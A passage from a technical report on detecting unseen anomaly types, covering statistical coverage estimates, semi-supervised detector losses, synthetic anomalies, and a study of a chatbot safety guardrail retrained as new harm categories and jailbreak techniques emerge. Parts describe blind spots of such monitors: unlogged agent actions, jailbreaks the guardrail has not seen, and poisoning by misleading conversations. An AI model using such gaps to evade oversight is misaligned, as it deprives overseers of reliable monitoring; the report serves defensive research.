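Channels that look for different things cause the opposite error. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* compares a review of patient records, which found adverse events in 441 patients, with complaints, claims and staff reports about 348 patients. Only 16 patients were in both groups. The formula would give a total of about 9,100 patients, but much of the gap arises because many reports were about problems that the record review did not count as adverse events.

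Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on the logs of AI agents. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions in runs of 316 to 353 actions each, while shutting down and restarting the components that forwarded the logs. Two logs recorded the agents' calls as they happened. A third record showed only the final state of the environment, so it missed actions that the agent later overwrote or undid. On average, 7% of the actions in a run were in none of the three records.

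With all three records, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs did not count because of technical faults, mostly while the laptop was asleep or low on battery. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. With only the two call logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. The same outages had removed records from both logs, so their overlap was little help in estimating how many actions were missing from both.

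In separate simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state could not show. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. In another test, an agent ran 86% of its actions through a tool that carried out many operations in one call, and no log listed those operations individually. The interval contained the true value 76% of the time for that agent and 20% for one built on a different model. The estimates gave no sign of a problem, so a builder has to examine how each log works to establish independence.

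These experiments count actions of all kinds and do not estimate u. Estimating u would require separate estimates for seen and unseen types, and each log would need enough incidents of unseen types. An anomaly type that leaves no trace in any channel would be missing from the estimate, just as the agents' unlisted operations were.

### Using unlabelled production data

Labelling production cases is expensive, so statisticians have tried to estimate a new class's share of them without labelling any. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines the problem as one where the builder has labelled examples of the known classes and unlabelled production cases, which may include one new class. The known classes can become more or less common, but each must look the same in production as in training.

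Without further assumptions, the problem has no unique solution. Suppose 60% of production anomalies are of known types and 40% are of a new type. The same data would result if only 30% were of known types and 70% were of a new type that sometimes looks exactly like the known ones. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) resolves this by assuming that the logarithm of the ratio between any two classes' probabilities is a linear function of chosen features of the data.

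One test of the method used a dataset of mobile phones in four price ranges, with the most expensive range held out as the new class. That class made up 40% of the 1,250 unlabelled phones. The method estimated 41.4%, with a 95% interval of 38.7% to 44.2%. PULSE, the method from the 2022 paper, gave a slightly closer estimate of 38.8%, but it was badly wrong about the known classes, putting one at 11% and another at 37% when each was 20%. PULSE also provides no interval.

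An error of one or two points is small when the new class makes up 40% of the data, but anomalies are usually rare. If 1% of a monitor's cases are anomalies and u is 40%, unseen types make up 0.4% of all cases, far less than the width of the interval in the phone test. The method is more promising for a pool of cases already known to be anomalies but not labeled by type, provided the pool is a fair sample. The method would also fail if known types looked different in production, for example because the training examples were injected faults. It could then count ordinary disk failures as a new type.

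### Covering combinations of conditions

Some gaps are unseen combinations of familiar conditions rather than new types. Pal and colleagues define a state for motion sensors by five factors: the activity, the user, the sensor's position, the surroundings and the objects involved. The number of possible states is the number of values for each factor, multiplied together. If each factor has four values, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible states, and 120 incidents can cover at most 12% of them.

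Software testers often use a less demanding measure, the share of all *pairs* of values that occur together at least once. Five factors with four values each have 160 such pairs. Each incident covers ten of them, and 16 well-chosen test cases can cover all 160. A builder deciding which faults to inject can use this measure to find missing combinations, such as a disk overload on the newest hardware.

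Like type coverage, this measure ignores how often each combination occurs, so it cannot replace an estimate of u. Some combinations may never occur in production, and others may behave no differently from their individual factors. The measure also covers only the factors the builder thought to list. A training set could include every pair of hardware model and workload and still contain no example of an anomaly caused by a software update.

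## Training and updating monitors for unseen types

The simplest way to handle a common unseen type is to collect examples of it and retrain. This does not help with types nobody has recorded yet. For those, a builder can choose a training objective that keeps the normal region closed, run a normal-only detector beside the supervised monitor, train on artificial anomalies, or search production data for new types and update the monitor after finding one.

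### Objectives that keep the normal region closed

Deep SAD scores each case by its distance d from a central point in the network's output. A threshold on d therefore bounds the normal region on every side. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which Ruff and colleagues defined in 2019. With n unlabelled cases and m labelled ones:

loss = 1/(n + m) × [ sum of d² over unlabelled cases + η × sum of d² over labelled normal cases + η × sum of 1/d² over labelled anomalies ] + weight penalty

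The d² terms pull normal and unlabelled cases towards the centre, which assumes that most unlabelled cases are normal. The 1/d² term pushes known anomalies away. The number η sets how much labelled cases count relative to unlabelled ones. Ruff and colleagues set it to 1, and values from 0.01 to 100 gave fairly similar results. The weight penalty keeps the network's weights small, which limits overfitting.

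The researchers also tried −d² as the term for anomalies. It has no lower limit, so the network could always reduce the loss by pushing anomalies further out, and training diverged. Another risk is that the network minimises the d² terms by mapping every input to the centre, without learning anything. They guarded against this by leaving constant terms out of the network. Labelled anomalies also help, because 1/d² becomes huge as they approach the centre.

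The hypersphere classifier is the network with a spherical boundary that Ruff and colleagues tested in 2021. It starts from the loss of an ordinary classifier, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Setting the probability of "normal" to exp(−d²) gives:

loss for a normal case = −log( exp(−d²) ) = d²

loss for a known anomaly = −log( 1 − exp(−d²) )

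The hypersphere classifier uses the same loss as Deep SAD for normal cases but penalises anomalies near the centre less heavily. An anomaly at a distance of 0.1 from the centre adds a loss of 4.6, compared with 100 in Deep SAD, so a harmless case mislabelled as an anomaly would probably do less damage. On two photograph benchmarks, the hypersphere classifier had an average AUC of 95.9% and 97.3%, compared with 94.5% and 96.7% for Deep SAD.

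The 2019 tests with a single known anomaly class are good evidence that a closed region helps, because eight of the nine anomaly classes tested were unseen. The table gives average AUC in percent when labelled anomalies make up 1% or 20% of the training data.

| Images | Normal-only | Deep SAD, 1% | Classifier, 1% | Deep SAD, 20% | Classifier, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 92.8 | 96.4 | 92.8 | 96.9 | 95.6 |
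| Clothing | 89.2 | 90.0 | 74.4 | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Photographs | 60.9 | 72.6 | 55.6 | 81.9 | 80.5 |

With few labels, the ordinary classifier did worse than the normal-only detector on clothing and photographs, while Deep SAD beat both on all three datasets. With many labels, Deep SAD's lead over the classifier almost disappeared on photographs but not on clothing.

A closed region is no guarantee. Ye and colleagues' Deep SAD monitor had one and still missed many wideband radio attacks.

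Small tables of measurements may not need a neural network. The older closed-region method by Görnitz and colleagues had the highest AUC, or tied for it, on five of six such datasets, but Ruff and colleagues had tuned its settings on part of the test data, which gave it an advantage. The datasets also don't divide anomalies into types, so they don't test detection of unseen types.

### Running a normal-only detector beside a supervised monitor

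A builder can also run both kinds of detector and raise an alarm whenever either one does. However much the detectors' errors overlap, the combined false positive rate is at most the sum of their individual rates, and recall on any anomaly type is at least that of the better detector for that type.

The table applies this to the two detectors in the earlier bell-curve example, with a total false positive rate of 5% and an unseen share, u, of 40%.

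| Detectors and their false positive rates | Recall on seen types | Recall on unseen types | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 5% | 99% | 13% | 65% |
| Normal-only, 5% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Both, 2.5% each | At least 98% | At least 52% | At least 79% |
| Supervised 1%, normal-only 4% | At least 95% | At least 60% | At least 81% |

If u were only 2%, the supervised monitor alone would have an overall recall of 97%, and the even split would still give at least 97%. In this example, the second detector adds protection against unseen types with little or no loss of overall recall. But the builder has to make both thresholds stricter, because if each detector kept a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate could reach 10%, or 9.75% if their false alarms were independent.

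Requiring both detectors to agree would cut false alarms, but it would also limit recall on unseen types to at most the supervised monitor's 13%. A chain of detectors can have the same weakness. For example, the final classifier in Kadel and colleagues' cluster monitor might discard the signal that an unfamiliar fault produces in the stages trained only on normal data.

Whether a normal-only detector or one trained with labelled anomalies works better alone depends heavily on the data. In *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023) compared their own detector, trained with ten labelled anomalies, with PatchCore, a normal-only detector that compares small patches of an image with stored patches of normal images. On solar cell defects, PatchCore had an AUC of 91.6% and their detector 85.0%. On digestive tract lesions, PatchCore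 had an AUC of 49.4%, no better than chance, and their detector 88.0%. These results are a reason not to rely on one kind of detector, although they don't measure performance on unseen types, because the labelled anomalies came from all types.

### Learning several kinds of abnormality

DRA, the open-set detector by Ding and colleagues, combines several detectors in one network. A shared part extracts features from an image, and four small parts, called heads, each compute a score:

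- One head learns from the known anomalies. It scores every patch of the image and averages the top 10%, because a defect may cover only a small area.
- Another does the same with artificial anomalies. The researchers make these by cutting a random rectangle out of a normal image, changing its colours and pasting it elsewhere in the image. For medical images, they use pictures from a glaucoma dataset instead.
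- A third subtracts the average features of five normal images and looks for anomalies in the difference.
- The last scores how normal the image looks as a whole.

The final anomaly score is the sum of the three abnormality scores minus the normality score. To measure what the parts contribute, Ding and colleagues trained on ten anomalies of a single type and tested on the other types. The table gives average AUC in percent.

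| Images | Known anomalies only | With artificial anomalies | All four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet defects | 78.8 | 82.4 | 93.5 |
| Fabric defects | 68.7 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| Solar cell defects | 69.6 | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Digestive tract lesions | 80.6 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

Adding the artificial-anomaly head helped the detector find all three kinds of manufacturing defect but made it worse at finding lesions. Ding and colleagues suggest that the artificial anomalies differed too much from the real ones.

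The choice of artificial anomaly matters even in the full detector. On carpet, pasted rectangles gave an AUC of 93.5%, while photographs of other industrial products gave 74.9%, below the 78.8% for known anomalies alone. On lesions, pasted rectangles gave 75.1% and the glaucoma pictures gave 84.4%. On all four datasets, the researchers' default choice scored best on the unseen test types. A builder can't use those scores to choose before deployment, so the gains in practice may be smaller.

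### Practising on held-out anomalies during training

Zhu and colleagues try to prepare a detector for unseen types by building something like a held-out-type test into training:

1. Sort the normal images into three clusters and pick two of them.
2. Combine one cluster with half of the known anomalies to make a training set, and the other cluster with the remaining half to make a validation set.
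3. Add artificial anomalies to both sets, using a different technique for each, so that the validation set contains a kind that is absent from the training set.
4. Repeat this to create seven pairs of sets, and train a separate model on each training set.
5. Update one shared model using the seven models' errors on their validation sets, and restart all seven from the shared model's weights for the next round.

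The update gives more weight to models that seem to generalise well. Only the shared model runs after deployment, so the extra computation happens only during training.

The gains on unseen types were small. Zhu and colleagues applied the method to DRA and DevNet and trained each on ten anomalies of one type. Average AUC over six sets of images rose from 82.3% to 83.8% for DRA and from 77.4% to 79.0% for DevNet. The largest gain for DRA was on lesions, from 82.2% to 85.4%. The 82.2% comes from Zhu and colleagues' own run of DRA. Ding and colleagues had reported 84.4%, and measured from that figure the gain would be one point.

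A simpler method could also provide part of the improvement. On four of the six sets, combining several copies of DRA with different random starting points raised average AUC by about half a point, compared with 1.8 points for the full method.

### Do synthetic anomalies widen coverage?

Like injected faults, synthetic anomalies may cover only what their designers thought of. AnomalyGen, a log generator by Li and colleagues, tries to avoid this limit by deriving anomalies from a program's source code, without running it. It maps which methods call one another, discards those that never lead to a log message, and traces the possible paths through the rest. A language model then joins the messages along each path into a sequence and removes sequences that contradict the code. For example, it generates logs for a permission change that succeeds and for one that the system refuses.

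For Hadoop, this produced 9,225 distinct log events, compared with 242 in the benchmark dataset. Log events are kinds of message, not anomaly types, so the increase does not measure type coverage. The additional events include some from error paths that no one has triggered in a fault-injection experiment, but only where the developers anticipated a problem well enough to log it.

The labelling step narrows coverage again. AnomalyGen labels a sequence as anomalous if it contains an error code or words such as "exception", "fail" or "invalid", and researchers reviewed a random 10% of the labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss new error codes and custom anomaly types. If a disk slowed down but every message still looked ordinary, the rules would probably label the sequence as normal, and a monitor trained on these labels could learn to ignore the slowdown.

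Adding the synthetic logs to the training data of three detectors raised F1 by 1.8 points on average. F1 rose most for an LSTM, a network that reads sequences, from 91.7% to 95.4%. Nearly all of that gain came from fewer false alarms, as precision rose from 89.0% to 96.1% while recall rose only from 94.4% to 94.7%. Li and colleagues did not hold out any anomaly types, so the experiment is not evidence of better recall on unseen types.

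Synthetic anomalies seem to widen coverage when they share a trace with real types missing from the training data. Blended faces share such a trace with the output of many deepfake methods, while pasted rectangles are a poor substitute for lesions. A builder can check this by holding out a real anomaly type and training the monitor with and without the synthetic data. If the synthetic data raises recall on the held-out type at the same false positive rate, it has helped the monitor detect a type it wasn't trained on.

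### Finding new types in production

Some types will still be missing after all this, so a monitor also needs updates. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe an update system at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company whose monitor screens conversations with chatbots for harmful content. The monitor, which they call a guardrail, is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. To find harm categories that nobody has named yet, the system looks for conversations that are unlike the training data:

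1. Convert each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Average its distance from the ten nearest training examples.
3. Keep it if that average is above the 99th percentile for the training examples themselves, each compared with the rest.
4. Group the kept conversations into clusters, and pass on any cluster with at least 30 members.
5. Have the security team decide whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

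The clustering step is necessary because the threshold alone would flag about 1% of traffic that resembles the training data, or 10,000 conversations in every million. Clustering also delays the discovery of rare types. If a type of harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, it would take about 3 million conversations to collect 30 cases, even if the distance test caught every one.

Once the team confirms a new type, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new harm category, the harmless examples stay on the same topic. For gambling, a harmful example might be a request for advice on which betting system to use, and a harmless one might be a question about how banks detect illegal payments. The guardrail then has to learn the difference in intent instead of flagging every mention of money.

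The system keeps all the examples that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones. Without the easy ones, the guardrail's false positive rate on the gambling test rose from 1.5% to 8.8%, and its F1 fell from 98.6% to 90.1%.

An update takes about 16 hours: 2 for people to confirm and describe the threat, 5 to generate examples, 3 to check and select them, and 6 to train. Some updates need an extra training stage, which brings the total to 24 hours. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats required an update, and the system handled 14 without a manual takeover. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, and the examples generated for that attack were poor.

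### What the updates achieved

Ming and colleagues tested every version of the guardrail on six threats, three of which were harm categories missing from the original training data. The table gives F1 in percent on those three. Each row adds training data to the version above it.

| Guardrail version | False territorial claims | Dangerous safety advice | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 |
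| Adds one jailbreak technique | 24.6 | 71.3 | 58.1 |
| Adds false territorial claims | 99.0 | 70.0 | 55.5 |
| Adds dangerous safety advice | 98.9 | 99.2 | 60.0 |
| Adds gambling | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Adds two more jailbreak techniques | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 |

Each category's score jumped when the guardrail trained on examples of it. The high scores after that point measure how well the system learns a new type once somebody has found it, while the earlier scores are closer to a held-out-type test with real dates. Training on other threats helped much less than training on the right one. Three updates without gambling examples raised F1 on gambling by less than eight points, and the fourth, which included them, raised it by almost 39.

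The improvement looks larger than it would on ordinary traffic because the test sets came largely from the guardrail's errors. The set for dangerous safety advice is also small, with 128 harmful and 56 harmless cases. Still, recall on gambling rose from 42.6% to 98.9% while the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%, so a lower threshold alone can't explain the improvement.

### What an update system can overlook

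An update system can only respond to threats that somebody reports or that its search finds. According to Ming and colleagues, missing harm categories are discovered mainly by customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through. They do not report how many of the 15 threats the distance test found, and the figure of 14 out of 15 excludes threats that nobody noticed. The 16 to 24 hours are counted from when the team begins to confirm a threat, which may be long after it first appeared, and faster retraining does not shorten that earlier delay.

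The distance test can also miss new harm that resembles familiar conversation. One harmful test case asks about hot pot in Chongqing but assumes the city is in South Korea. The question's embedding may be close to those of ordinary questions about food. Ming and colleagues found a similar problem in AdaptiveGuard, another system that retrains when inputs look unusual. Its detector never flagged the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice as unusual, so the system never retrained on them, and its F1 on the territorial claims was only 18.8%.

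Random audits can find such cases, but finding rare types takes a lot of reading. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in 10,000. They can use a distance test to find suspicious clusters and spend most of their time on those, while reserving a fixed share for random cases.

Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation even though it slows the process, because without it an attacker could mistrain the guardrail by sending many misleading conversations.

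### Sorting recorded failures into types

A log of failures is more useful once it is sorted into types, but sorting it by hand takes a lot of work. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) automates this sorting for robots and self-driving cars. The method takes a video of each failure and selects frames that differ clearly from one another, working outwards from the moment of failure. A model that reads images and text then writes an explanation of what went wrong. A language model groups the explanations into types several times, using differently worded prompts, and merges the results into one taxonomy. Finally, it assigns each failure to a type and marks those that fit none.

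Grouping failures by explanation can bring together those that look different but have the same cause, such as a robot dropping a pot and dropping a cup. The method also counts how often each type occurs, which a builder needs to estimate u. Failures that fit no existing type are candidates for new types.

The quality of the taxonomy depends on the explanations. Gupta and colleagues compared their explanations of robot failures in kitchen tasks with experts' explanations, using a language model to judge whether they agreed. They agreed in 76% of 100 simulated failures but only 57% of 30 real ones. The best of the other models tested agreed with the experts in 46% of the simulated failures, so better models may improve the results. For now, people should check each new type before adding it to the training data. The method also starts from episodes already known to be failures, so it cannot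 find failures that nobody noticed.

### Do updates erase older types?

A neural network that trains only on new examples can forget older ones. Sangfor avoids this by training each version from the same base model on all the data kept so far. This takes more computation, but each round adds only 2,000 to 2,800 examples, compared with about 200,000 for the original version. Engineers can also discard a bad update without leaving traces of it in later versions.

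The guardrail lost little performance on older types over the six updates. After the last update, no score on the six threats was more than 0.6 points below its level just after the guardrail trained on that threat. Results on general safety tests also held up, apart from a temporary four-point drop on one test after the gambling update.

The rule for releasing a new version allows larger losses than these results show. F1 on an older threat can fall by up to five points relative to the previous version, so small losses could add up over many rounds. Comparing each version's F1 on every type with the best earlier score for that type would prevent this.

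The rule also covers only threats that the guardrail has already trained on. After the update for false territorial claims, F1 fell from 78.2% to 70.8% on a public set of 500 attacks using a technique not yet in the training data. The set contains only harmful cases, so recall fell from about 64% to 55%. The guardrail recovered once it trained on that technique, but a builder who retests only the seen types would miss such a loss. Keeping a few anomaly types permanently out of training, and testing the guardrail on them after every update, would give some warning.
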